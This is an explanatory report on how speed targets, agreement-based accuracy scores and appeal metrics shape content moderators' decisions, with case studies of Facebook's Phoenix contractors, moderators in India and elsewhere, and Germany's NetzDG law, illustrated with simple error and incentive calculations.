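# How speed targets, appeal rates and satisfaction scores change enforcement decisions, and what this does to AI safety classifiers

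## How review teams are measured and how a measure can change a decision

Content moderators check what people post online against a platform's rules and then make an enforcement decision, which is a choice to remove, restrict, ban, report or take no action. Bank analysts who review alerts about suspicious payments do similar work, as do call-centre agents who settle claims and complaints, and patent examiners and immigration judges who rule on applications. They all take a case from a queue, compare it with a rule and make a decision that affects someone else.

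Employers count how many cases reviewers close, how long each case takes, how often a second reviewer agrees with the outcome and how often the affected person objects. They need these measures to run the work, but the measures may also change it. *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland summary of research on moderators in India, puts their load at around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds per item. A moderator with 19 seconds may make the same decisions as one with two minutes, or may make different ones. This matters beyond the individual post because companies keep many of these decisions as labels, which serve as the right answers when they train and test automatic reviewers.

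### One post, from report to appeal

Most large services handle a post in roughly the same stages. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes these stages. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote it after two years of talks with six companies, including Meta, Google and Reddit. For example, a user uploads a video, software compares it with databases of known forbidden material and finds no match, and the video goes live within seconds. Later, another user reports it, or a classifier (a model that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule) flags it, and the video joins a queue for human review. It usually stays visible while it waits, though the platform may show it to fewer people.

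*Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association, defines two measures of speed. Response time is the time from the report to a completed decision, and time to action is the time from the upload to that decision. Reports usually spend most of the response time waiting in a queue. TikTok reported a median of 3.05 hours to act on user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Reviewers can have spent hardly any of that time looking at the content.

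A third clock starts when a reviewer opens the video. Platforms call the time it measures review time or handling time. Call centres use average handle time, the mean time a worker spends on one call or case, including writing it up. A throughput target sets either a required number of decisions per shift or a maximum time per decision. When the reviewer decides, the video counts as one closed item. If the reviewer removes it, it also counts as an action. The action rate is the share of closed items that end in an action.

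An auditor then judges a sample of these decisions again, and the agreement score is the share on which the auditor reaches the same decision. Companies often call this score "accuracy" or "quality", which assumes that the auditor is right. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes a second method, reverse quality sampling, in which the quality team adds cases with known answers to the ordinary queue and checks how reviewers decide them. When two ordinary reviewers happen to get the same item, managers can also measure consistency, which is how often their decisions match. One reviewer's file can include all of these measures and others. TSPA's *Common Types of Data in Trust & Safety* lists accuracy, review time, volume, consistency, action rates and the rate of skipped cases among performance data.

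Finally, the uploader may appeal. The appeal rate is the share of decisions that the affected person contests, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that in the first two years of the EU's platform law, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels and the platforms reversed 30% of them. TSPA's guide instead calls the share of appeals that succeed the "successful appeal rate" and uses "overturn rate" for reversals divided by all decisions, or by all actions. If reviewers close 1,000 items and remove 110, and 22 of the uploaders appeal and 11 win, the overturn rate could be reported as 50% of appeals, 10% of removals or 1.1% of all decisions.

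Satisfaction measures come from outside this chain. They include scores built from ratings, complaints or thumbs up and down, and platforms may also track how many users return or close their accounts. A user can be unhappy with a correct decision, so a satisfaction score does not measure whether decisions are correct.

The reviewer may now be an AI system. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI was doing half of Meta's content review and that the company expected the share to grow by the end of the year. In November Meta said that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that claim alongside complaints from Meta's own staff that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Counting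 mistakes, whether a person or a machine made them, requires someone to judge what the right answer was.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is action taken against something the rules allow, and a false negative is a failure to act against something they forbid. TSPA's guide to quality adds two more errors, wrong selection and technical error. In a wrong selection, the reviewer acts but picks the wrong action or rule. In a technical error, the reviewer decides correctly on the information at hand, but missing context or a software bug makes the result wrong. The invented counts below exclude these two errors and extend the example of 1,000 closed items.

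| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 80 | 30 (false positives) | 110 |
| Left up | 20 (false negatives) | 870 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of removals that were right, here 80 of 110, or 73%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the reviewers caught, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design* (Stamos, 2026), taught at Stanford, defines accuracy as the share of all judgments that were right, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%.

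That last number can be misleading. A reviewer who left up all 1,000 of these posts without looking would score 90%, with a recall of zero. When most of the queue is harmless, a reviewer can get a high agreement score while hardly reviewing anything. The score also weighs both kinds of error equally, which the people who run these teams often do not want. TSPA's guide to metrics gives the example of an imminent risk of serious physical harm, where it may be worth accepting several false positives for every false negative.

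The table also leaves out every post that nobody reported and no classifier flagged. To account for these, a platform has to draw a random sample of everything on the service and have skilled reviewers judge it. This gives an estimate of prevalence, the overall rate of violations. It is expensive because most of the sample breaks no rules.

### Why managers count

The simplest reason is that the queue never ends, so faster review is always useful. Ofcom doubts in its report that moderators could ever "clear the backlog" in a meaningful sense. Once they had dealt with every user report and every confident flag, they would still have a larger pool of less confident flags to review, some of which would turn out to be violations.

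Waiting also does damage, because the post is usually still up. In an example from Ofcom, one item in a queue is very probably extreme hate speech and gets 100 views an hour. Another is milder and less certain, but it has gone viral, with 10,000 views an hour and rising. A three-hour wait means some 300 views of the first and at least 30,000 of the second. A platform can reorder the queue, which moves the wait from one item to the other, or it can hire more moderators. Hiring costs money, and if the ordering already works well, each extra moderator deals with less harmful material than the last, so getting more decisions out of the existing staff looks cheaper.

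Reviewers need checks because they hold power over other people's speech and accounts, they make mistakes, and a whole office can make the same mistake if a training update fails to reach it. Regulators have also started to ask for figures. In its *Draft Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, Ofcom tells providers of large or multi-risk services to set targets for both the speed of action and the accuracy of decisions, and to balance the two. Services were due to implement the codes from 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom* entry.

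Volume and handling time are easier to check than correctness. The event log already records them, whereas checking correctness takes a second review, which managers can arrange for only a sample of decisions. Max Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* makes a similar distinction between operational metrics, which count what a platform's systems did, and evaluation metrics such as precision and recall, which require a person to judge whether the decision was right. Even published accuracy figures tend to cover only one kind of error. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct. That is a precision figure, so it doesn't show how many violations the systems missed.

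### The multitask argument

In the standard economic account, rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw attention away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, started from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the opponents are right under conditions they state exactly. A worker has limited attention, which the employer wants spread over several tasks, but the employer can reward only what it can observe. A reward for the visible task raises the return on attention spent there, so the worker shifts attention to it from the other tasks.

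The simplest formal version has two tasks. Holmström (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, uses quantity sold and the firm's reputation; for a reviewer the pair would be volume and care. Let e₁ be the attention that goes to volume and e₂ the attention that goes to care. The log records volume exactly. An audit records care with an error ε, whose variance is σ². Pay consists of a fixed wage β plus a reward on each measure:

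pay = β + α₁e₁ + α₂(e₂ + ε)

The effort costs the reviewer C(e₁ + e₂), which depends only on the total. If r stands for the reviewer's dislike of risk, the job is worth

β + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ − C(e₁ + e₂) − ½rα₂²σ²

to the person doing it. An extra minute of attention costs the same wherever it goes, so the reviewer spends it where the reward is higher. If α₁ is larger than α₂, all of it goes to volume. Both tasks get attention only when α₁ = α₂. The employer could try to raise α₂ to match, but then pay swings with the luck of the audit, and the employer has to compensate the reviewer for that risk. The noisier the audit, the weaker the reward on care must be, and the reward on volume has to come down with it. With no measure of care at all, the best reward on both is zero.

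Holmström and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage will still put in some effort, because up to a point they like working or at least do not mind it. Such workers have no reason to prefer one task to another, so they will divide their time as the employer asks. If work done without any care is worth nothing, any reward for volume drives care to zero and makes the job worthless, while a penalty on volume drives volume to zero. A fixed wage is therefore better, even for a worker who does not mind risk. The paper proves this for a home-remodelling contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail.

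The all-or-nothing result holds only if the cost function has volume and care drawing on exactly the same stock of attention. If the two compete only partly, effort shifts only partly, and if they help each other, rewarding volume also improves care. That last case is plausible for reviewers, since someone who knows the rulebook by heart is likely to be both faster and more often right. The argument should apply most strongly where the only way left to go faster is to look at less.

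Many review teams also differ from the model because they work to a target rather than a steady rate per item. Holmström's lecture discusses a salesperson who gets a monthly bonus for passing a threshold, and who pushes sales into the next month once the target is either safe or out of reach. By the same logic, a reviewer who is behind near the end of a shift feels all the pressure at once, while one who is comfortably ahead feels almost none, so any errors should cluster in time.

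In a variant of the model, workers can manipulate the measure. The employer values only one activity, but a second, worthless one raises the score just as well. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, the American bank, which tracked its branch managers' sales daily and tightened their goals until some of them opened accounts for customers without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties. Reviewers can manipulate an agreement score in a similar but milder way, since they can raise it by getting better at guessing the auditor's decision instead of judging posts better.

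This theory only predicts how reviewers will behave. The 1991 paper supports it with facts about how firms set pay. For example, piece rates are rare in manufacturing, and factories that use them often monitor quality closely. Those facts fit the theory, but they describe what employers do and don't show whether a particular target has changed a reviewer's decision.

### Four ways a measure can act

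The most direct effect of a speed target is that reviewers check less. A reviewer can save time by watching only ten seconds of a long video, or by not opening the link or the user's history. TSPA's guide to metrics lists these choices among the factors that determine review time. A reviewer who sees less will make more errors, and without further information one would expect both missed violations and wrongful enforcement to increase.

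Drift to the least-effort decision is different because it pushes errors in one direction. The least-effort decision is the one that takes the reviewer the fewest steps or the least explanation. Time pressure will tend to produce false negatives if removing a post means picking a rule from a menu and leaving it up takes one key, and false positives if the tool is designed the other way round. The direction doesn't depend on the speed target alone, so a claim that speed targets cause over-removal or under-removal is incomplete unless it also describes the review screen and who asks reviewers for reasons.

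Reviewers who have some control over their queue can also choose easy cases. The moderators described in the University of Queensland's summary often took the quickest items first. Each decision may be as good as before, but the slow and difficult cases are handled worse, because they stay up, wait or go to a colleague.

Fourth, a measure can lead reviewers to copy the answer they expect from whoever checks their work, even without time pressure. Reviewers whose standing depends on agreement with an auditor, as at Facebook's contractors, have reason to predict the auditor's decision. When the auditor's decision differs from the written rule, they score higher by following the auditor.

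### Telling a changed decision from a faster one

Testing whether a measure changes decisions requires comparing how the same cases, or cases that are similar on average, are judged under different measures. A drop in handling time is not enough evidence by itself, because practice or a better tool would also produce one. Comparing error rates between rushed and slower decisions doesn't help much either, because hard cases take longer and go wrong more often whatever the target.

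Reverse quality sampling comes close to this. Suppose a team feeds 100 known posts into the queue, half of them violations. Before a new speed target, reviewers remove 45 of the violations and 5 of the harmless posts. If they get the same results afterwards in half the time, they have only become faster. If they now remove 40 violations and 10 harmless posts, they are checking less. If they remove 35 and 2, they have become more inclined to leave posts up. The action rate is 50% both before the target and when reviewers check less, so a manager who watched only that rate would miss the change. The method works only if the planted posts look like ordinary ones, and old examples may not resemble what reviewers see now.

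Reviewers' preference for easy cases can be detected from the items they skip and the age and type of the posts still waiting. Planted cases will not reveal it if reviewers have to take them in order. Copying auditors' decisions is harder to detect, because the usual check compares reviewers' decisions with those same auditors' decisions. Detecting it requires an independent judge whose answers reviewers cannot anticipate, and preferably cases on which the auditors' known habits differ from the written rule. A rise in agreement with the auditors would be good evidence of copying if the independent judge found no improvement.

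Outsiders can seldom plant test cases in a review queue, but they can compare decisions before and after a target changed on a known date, or compare faster and slower reviewers who received cases more or less at random. If the mix of cases may have shifted when the target changed, as it does before an election, a jump in removals is weak evidence that the target caused it. In interviews, reviewers can explain things that logs don't contain, such as which button is quicker and why nobody opens the links, but they can't say how many decisions in a thousand came out differently as a result.

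## Facebook reviewers scored by agreement with an auditor

The best-described case of reviewers having a reason to copy their auditors comes from Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for Cognizant, an outsourcing company. Most of what outsiders know about the scoring there comes from Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), a report for the technology site The Verge based on interviews with a dozen current and former employees. Cognizant announced in October 2019 that it would leave content moderation, as Newton reported in *A Facebook content moderation vendor is quitting the business* (2019).

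### How Facebook and Cognizant made the score

Reviewers opened posts one at a time in a Facebook program called the Single Review Tool and decided whether each post broke the rules and, if so, which rule. A reviewer whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 of these decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random, and a Cognizant quality assurance employee judged those posts again. Facebook's own staff then checked some of the auditor's decisions, and the agreement score was based on both rounds. Facebook called the score "accuracy" and told its contractors to put it ahead of every other measure.

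The target was 95%, which Cognizant had never met for long. The site's score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and it stood near 92% when Newton's report appeared. Reviewers who fell below 95% risked losing their jobs. They first got coaching and a remedial programme, which three former reviewers said was often a pretext for pushing people out.

A correct removal still counted as an error if the reviewer had picked the wrong rule. At a site scoring 92%, the 8% of audited decisions marked as errors therefore included some posts that were rightly removed. Newton doesn't break down the errors by type, so the score can't be converted into a rate of false positives or false negatives.

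### What the score rewarded

Reviewers at Phoenix had several sets of rules, so to keep the point they had to guess which instruction the auditor would go by. If both had worked from one clear set, reviewers could have predicted the auditor's decision by applying the rules. Newton lists the public rules, a longer internal version, the reviewers' own discussions and almost daily guidance on Workplace, Facebook's internal social network. Workplace ranked posts by engagement, so old instructions could appear above new ones. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because of an outdated post at the top of their feed. After events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell reviewers to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up.

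The need to name the right rule also made removal the riskier choice. Suppose a reviewer thinks that the auditor would remove a post with probability p and that, if so, the two of them would name the same rule with probability q. Leaving the post up earns the point with probability 1 − p, and removing it earns the point with probability pq. Removal is the better bet only when

p > 1 / (1 + q)

If the rule is obvious, q is 1 and the reviewer should remove any post that the auditor would more likely than not remove. If the post could count as either bullying or hate speech and q is 0.6, the reviewer should remove it only when the auditor is more than 62.5% likely to do so. A reviewer who cared only about the score would therefore leave up some posts that probably broke the rules, producing more false negatives. This follows from the scoring rule, but none of Newton's interviewees describes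 reasoning this way, and a reviewer who spends less than 30 seconds on a post is unlikely to do the calculation. Reviewers could still learn the habit from experience if they kept losing points for removals.

When Miguel was unsure about a decision, he could raise his hand and ask a subject-matter expert, a contractor who knew the rules better. But asking took time, and although Miguel had no formal quota, managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count, which could reach 400, slipped into the 200s. Asking Facebook itself was harder. Every reviewer Newton asked about this said Cognizant's managers discouraged questions to Facebook, apparently because they feared annoying the client.

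Without an answer from Facebook, staff at the site made up their own. Three former reviewers told Newton that the rules on erotic asphyxiation had a gap, and that a team leader filled it by allowing images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin. A rule like that can raise agreement within one office while making its decisions differ more from those of other offices.

### When both people make the same mistake

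Miguel objected to the score because "accuracy is only judged by agreement". He told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

The problem gets worse when only one reviewer in the office knows the rule. Suppose the auditors misread a rule and so get 6 of every 100 posts wrong. A reviewer who shares the misreading but makes no other mistakes scores 100%, while one who applies the written rule perfectly scores 94% and misses the target. Over time the better reviewer will either learn the misreading or leave, and either way the site's score goes up while its decisions get worse.

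Facebook's second check guarded against this, because its staff could overrule an auditor and had no obvious reason to share a local misreading. But they checked only some of the auditor's decisions, which covered a small sample of the reviewer's work, and Newton doesn't report how many they checked. No round of checking would have caught a misreading that came from Facebook's own guidance.

A high score can also hide a lot of disagreement on hard posts. A policy manager at the site, whom Newton calls Brad, said most of what reviewers saw was mild, often photos someone had reported only because they didn't want to see them. Suppose 80 posts in 100 are that easy, and reviewer and auditor agree on all of them. A score of 92% then means they agreed on only 12 of the other 20, or 60%. Even the 95% target would require agreement on only 15 of them. The 80% is invented, but any large share of easy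 posts has the same effect.

### What 55 audits can show

Even if the auditors were always right, 55 decisions would be too few to judge a reviewer each week. With a 95% target, a reviewer who makes two errors passes (53 of 55, or 96.4%), but a third error puts them below target (52 of 55, or 94.5%).

Take a reviewer who, over thousands of posts, would agree with the auditor exactly 95% of the time. If Facebook draws the posts at random, the number of errors in a week follows a binomial distribution:

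P(k errors) = C(55, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

The chance of no errors is 6.0%, of one error 17.2% and of two errors 24.5%. These add up to 47.7%, so a reviewer whose true rate is exactly on target still misses it in about 52% of weeks. By the same calculation, a reviewer whose true rate is 97% misses it in about 23% of weeks. The last column below gives the results if the manager combines four weeks of audits before judging anyone.

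| True agreement rate | Below target in one week (55 audits) | Below target over four weeks (220 audits) |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 83% | 94% |
| 95% | 52% | 42% |
| 97% | 23% | 3% |
| 99% | 2% | under 1% |

A reviewer at 97% has about a 65% chance of missing the target at least once in any four weeks through bad luck alone. A weaker reviewer at 92% still passes about one week in six. Pooling four weeks separates the two much better, although it doesn't help someone whose true rate is exactly 95%. Newton doesn't say how many low weeks led to dismissal, so these figures describe the weekly score, not the risk of losing the job. They also hold only if a reviewer's true rate stays the same from week to week. Conflicting instructions after a mass shooting would lower everyone's rate at once, and scores would vary more than the table shows.

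Facebook's target varied by site. In June 2019, Newton published a second report, about Cognizant's site in Tampa. A summary in the local paper Creative Loafing Tampa Bay gave the target there as 98% and said the site regularly missed it. If Tampa also audited about 55 decisions per reviewer each week, two errors would have been enough to fail, and a reviewer whose true agreement rate was 98% would have failed in 30% of weeks.

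The noise affects behaviour as well as fairness. In the multitask model, a noisier audit makes rewarding care more expensive because the worker bears more risk. At Phoenix, reviewers bore that risk on $15 an hour, and the easiest way to reduce it was to get errors cancelled.

### Winning the point back

Reviewers could dispute an error with the auditor, which the site called "getting the point back". One point was worth 1.8 percentage points of the weekly score. In almost two thirds of the weeks when a reviewer with a true rate of 97% misses the target, they have exactly three errors, so one successful dispute is enough to pass. Disputes help a reviewer with a true rate of 95% even more. If that reviewer can get one error in three reversed, the share of weeks below target falls from 52% to 28%, nearly as low as if their true rate were 97%.

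It therefore made sense for reviewers to dispute every error, including those the auditor had marked correctly. By the time of Newton's report, Cognizant had responded by requiring a subject-matter expert to approve a dispute before it could reach the auditor. Reviewers who had lost too many points could also take a case to Facebook, but Newton heard that Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook had worked through its backlog.

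Even an honest dispute system will also tend to raise scores without reviewers judging posts any better. A reviewer will contest a wrongly marked error but has no reason to report an error that the auditor missed.

Cognizant banned reviewers from lobbying auditors, but two former auditors told Newton that reviewers did it regularly. One of them, whom Newton calls Randy, sometimes found reviewers waiting at his car after work. Five or six times in a year, someone tried to intimidate him into changing a decision, and he began to carry a concealed gun to work. Bob Duncan, who ran Cognizant's moderation business in North America, said that the company would investigate and would have acted if managers had known about the gun.

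Randy does not say that he ever gave in. An auditor who gave in would have changed both the reviewer's score and the record of the right answer. Auditors earned only a dollar an hour more than the reviewers they scored and worked in the same building, so the site gave them little protection from this kind of pressure.

### The case for a single standard

Facebook scored agreement to keep decisions consistent across a large workforce. By the end of 2018 it had about 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites, working in over 50 languages. In *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook* (2018), Ellen Silver, its vice president of operations, wrote that the company wanted to keep personal views out of decisions, so in theory two people who reviewed the same post would always decide the same way. When they didn't, the rule might be too vague, and weekly audits helped the company find such cases.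 Facebook also audited the auditors.

The Phoenix site shows why a company would want this. Several of Newton's interviewees said colleagues had come to believe the conspiracy videos they reviewed, and Miguel suspected that one co-worker was a Holocaust denier. Few people would want that reviewer to decide posts about the Holocaust by personal judgment. Some of Facebook's distinctions were also too fine for reviewers to reach independently. From January 2019, writing "I hate all men" still broke the rules unless the user had just been through a break-up. Without a common standard, the decision on such a post would depend on who reviewed it.

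An agreement score can therefore improve a decision when a reviewer applies the written rule instead of their own view. Miguel did this with rules he thought made no sense.

A company can also raise agreement by making the job easier to learn. Facebook's *A Second Update on Our Civil Rights Audit* (2019) described an American pilot in which some reviewers handled only hate speech, instead of a mix that could include bullying and nudity. Civil rights groups had complained that reviewers removed posts meant to fight discrimination by drawing attention to it. Facebook hoped specialists would make fewer such mistakes, but reported no results when it announced the pilot.

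Facebook's replies to criticism mostly concerned matters other than the accuracy score. Before Newton's report, Silver and Facebook (2018) had both denied that reviewers had quotas and said that the company encouraged them to take the time they needed. Miguel's account fits the denial of quotas better than the claim about time. When Newton visited the site, a Facebook spokeswoman said that the stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. Osofsky (2019), in *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, then promised standard contracts and regular audits of the contracting companies, but these covered working conditions, such as facilities, breaks and psychological support, and he did not mention the accuracy score.

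### How far a dozen interviews go

Newton's interviewees made up about 1% of the site's workforce. All of them had signed non-disclosure agreements, several had left in distress, and people who were content with the job had less reason to risk talking to a reporter. The five workers Newton met on the official visit were more likely to speak well of the job, since they had volunteered and their boss was sitting beside them.

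The interviews provide the strongest evidence on how the scoring worked, because Newton heard about it from both reviewers and former auditors. The evidence on how common threats were is weaker, because the detail comes mainly from Randy. There is very little evidence on whether the scoring changed decisions. Reviewers describe following outdated instructions and disputing their marks, but none recalls deciding against their own reading of a rule to match an auditor. The scoring gave them a clear reason to do so, but it would take an independent review of their decisions to find out how often they did, if at all.

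### Nairobi, and how Meta measures correctness now

Some of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and its contractor Sama, brought by former Sama reviewers in Nairobi. The reviewers had used the same Single Review Tool. They said in sworn statements that Meta used it to set an average handling time and an accuracy target, and that the results affected their pay. Sama also offered tools that blurred disturbing images, but one reviewer swore that blurring took extra time and led to wrong decisions, which brought a penalty. If so, the score discouraged reviewers from protecting themselves. Sama denied that it judged poor performance by speed or volume, and said that it enforced its quality standards itself.

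Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), accepted the reviewers' account of the metrics and the pay in an interim ruling based on written statements. Another court has since reviewed that ruling. The reviewers' account goes further than the Phoenix interviews, where the score threatened people's jobs but Newton did not report a link to pay. Meta lost its appeal against being sued in Kenya, as the Associated Press reported in *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. In April 2026 a judge ordered a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses to face cross-examination over disputed statements, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The full hearing had not yet begun. By November Sama was liquidating and blaming the lawsuits, as Perrigo reported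 in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

Meta now publishes a precision figure for each platform as a whole. Meta's *Precision* describes the method, in which people relabel a sample of the posts Meta acted against. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year. The similarity to Phoenix's 92% is a coincidence, because the Phoenix score also covered posts that reviewers left up and counted wrong reasons as errors. Neither page gives a target for individual reviewers.

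Adding a third labeller makes careless mistakes much less likely to decide the outcome. If each person is independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority vote is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. The third labeller doesn't help if all three have learned the same misreading.

Training can also change the standard itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed workflows, which had altered how people labelled the samples, and the estimate treats those labels as correct.

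## Time limits for moderators in India and under German law

Miguel, the reviewer in Phoenix, had no formal quota, but his managers asked questions when his daily count dropped. Moderators in India often work to explicit targets. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 of them about how they reach a decision, and some shared their screens so the researchers could watch. At 1,500 items a shift, these moderators had about 19 seconds per item, or 17 if they took an hour's break. Employers also expected at least 95% accuracy, which allowed at most 75 mistakes a shift.

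### Four steps to hide a post, two to remove it

One of the 16, a 28-year-old woman, reviewed audio for an Indian social media platform. The researchers watched her screen and saw that removing a post or ending a live stream took two steps, while reducing a post's visibility took four. She told them she would never recommend reducing visibility because of the time it took, and she skipped the items flagged for it. As a result, posts such as impersonations often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them, according to *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025).

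Two extra steps matter a lot when a moderator has 19 seconds for the whole decision. If each step takes three seconds, she has 13 seconds to look at a post she removes, but only seven to look at one whose visibility she reduces. If she always looked for 13 seconds, she would run six seconds over each time she reduced a post's visibility. After 100 such posts, she would be ten minutes behind, or about 31 items.

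Skipping also may not have hurt her accuracy score, if auditors sampled only completed decisions. Chatterjee and colleagues say that moderators favoured content they could handle quickly without attracting a supervisor's attention.

The researchers describe the effect of the extra steps in two ways. In their article, the moderator skips the item and it stays up, which is a false negative. In the University of Queensland's statement, Chatterjee says that moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such content altogether, because removal took two steps instead of four. This is a wrong selection, with a harsher penalty than the rules prescribed. Both choices save time, and which one a moderator makes probably depends on whether the tool allows skipping and whether anyone notices.

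The moderator's explanation is good evidence that time was her reason. It doesn't show how many posts were affected, or whether she would have used the four-step option under a looser target. The researchers recommend giving different enforcement actions the same number of steps. A platform that did so could check whether moderators reduced visibility more often.

### Highlighted words and private lists

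Another moderator, who reviewed text and images, used software that highlighted suspicious words in yellow. A supervisor had told the moderator to make sure none of the highlighted words remained on a profile. During a screen-share, the researchers watched the moderator delete these words without considering the context. Working this way, the moderator would delete a highlighted word from a joke or a quotation as well as from an insult. Abuse without any highlighted words would presumably get through, although the researchers don't report a case of this.

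The time limit wasn't the only cause, since the supervisor had ordered the shortcut. The tools also made context harder to find, because software that sorts content into queues often separates a comment from its conversation. A moderator who wanted to know whether a comment was a joke would first have to find the rest of the thread.

Over time, moderators also reduced the long guidelines to personal lists of "dos and don'ts", which covered a few clear violations they could remember. A good list may be as accurate as the full text for common violations, but it works less well for rare or ambiguous cases. A moderator whose list covers 95% of the items in the queue can ignore the rest of the rulebook and still meet a 95% accuracy target.

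Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". Moderators looked for a decision they could defend, which isn't always the one a colleague would have made. Those with little job security had a lot at stake. One freelancer's work group received a message saying that anyone who couldn't complete the targets might leave.

### Seconds per item in other countries

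Moderators elsewhere report similar or shorter times. The human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an Equidem investigator quotes a moderator in Colombia who had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift, averaging 7 to 12 seconds each.

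Those two figures don't fit together well. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take only three hours and 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow 29 seconds per case. An older account has a similar gap. A TikTok moderator in Colombia told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*Behind TikTok's boom*, 2022) that he had a target of 900 videos a day and about 15 seconds to view each one. He worked seven hours a day, excluding breaks, which comes to 28 seconds per video. Perhaps he spent the remaining time choosing a rule and loading the next video. The 7 to 12 seconds may likewise cover only part of the work on a case. Such figures are hard to compare between sites without knowing which parts of the work they include.

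GIZ, the German government's development agency, has published two reports based on expert interviews and consultations in Africa and Asia. In *Engineered precarities* (2026), one expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and another said that moderators could not skip any tickets they received. Under that rule, the Indian audio moderator would have had to decide on the posts she skipped, and removing them would have been quicker than reducing their visibility. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026) adds that employers often demand 98% to 99% accuracy, and concludes that the pace is incompatible with careful review. This second report draws heavily on Equidem's research, so the two organisations' findings on targets and penalties are not fully independent.

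A lot of pay can depend on these targets. According to Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, bonuses made up as much as 70% of pay, and one worker in Ghana put his at 72%. Equidem recommends a cap of 25%. In the multitask model, a bonus worth 70% of pay draws workers' attention strongly towards whatever the employer measures. Employers measure quality as well as speed, but moderators can't necessarily meet both targets. A moderator in Colombia complained in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* that managers told staff to go faster, then took away their bonuses for missing a quality standard that changed every month.

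All these reports document working conditions, but none measures error rates. Nobody re-reviewed a sample of the moderators' decisions, and the researchers mostly spoke to people whom the conditions had affected. The accounts make it plausible that short time limits cause errors, and the Indian study describes specific ways this happens. Studies of patent examiners and immigration judges provide better causal evidence on how time per case affects decisions.

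### Germany's 24-hour deadline

Governments can also set time limits. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came into force in October 2017. It required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts within seven days. A company that systematically failed to comply risked a fine of up to €50 million.

The 24-hour deadline limits how long a company can take to respond, not how long a moderator can spend on a decision. It is about 4,500 times as long as the 19 seconds an Indian moderator has for an item. A company can meet it without rushing moderators if it hires enough of them or puts complaints at the front of the queue. The deadline shortens the time per decision only if the company tries to meet it with too few moderators.

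Critics expected a different problem. Human Rights Watch and the UN's rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression were among those who warned of "overblocking", according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The platforms faced fines for leaving illegal posts up, but the law set no comparable fine for deleting legal ones. Suppose a platform thinks a post is illegal with probability p. Leaving an illegal post up costs it f, and deleting a legal one costs it c, perhaps in lost traffic or bad publicity. Deleting is the cheaper choice when

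p > c / (c + f)

If the two costs are equal, the platform should delete only posts that are more likely illegal than not. If f is nine times c, it should delete any post with more than a 10% chance of being illegal. A deadline limits how long the platform can investigate to become surer either way.

The wording of the law weakened this incentive. The fines were for systematic failure, so one illegal post left up by mistake added little to a company's expected fines. The seven-day limit also gave moderators time to assess posts that were not obviously illegal. The formula therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which could have been close to zero.

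### What the removal figures showed

The German law required platforms to publish reports on the complaints they received. According to slides from VOX-Pol (2024), a research network that studies online extremism, Twitter deleted 28,645 of 264,818 reported posts (10.8%) in the first half of 2018, Facebook 362 of 1,704 (21.2%) and YouTube 58,297 of 214,827 (27.1%). *Germany's NetzDG*, a Counter Extremism Project study of these first reports, concluded that the law had not driven platforms to "take down, ask later", but that it was unclear whether the law had done much to prevent hate speech.

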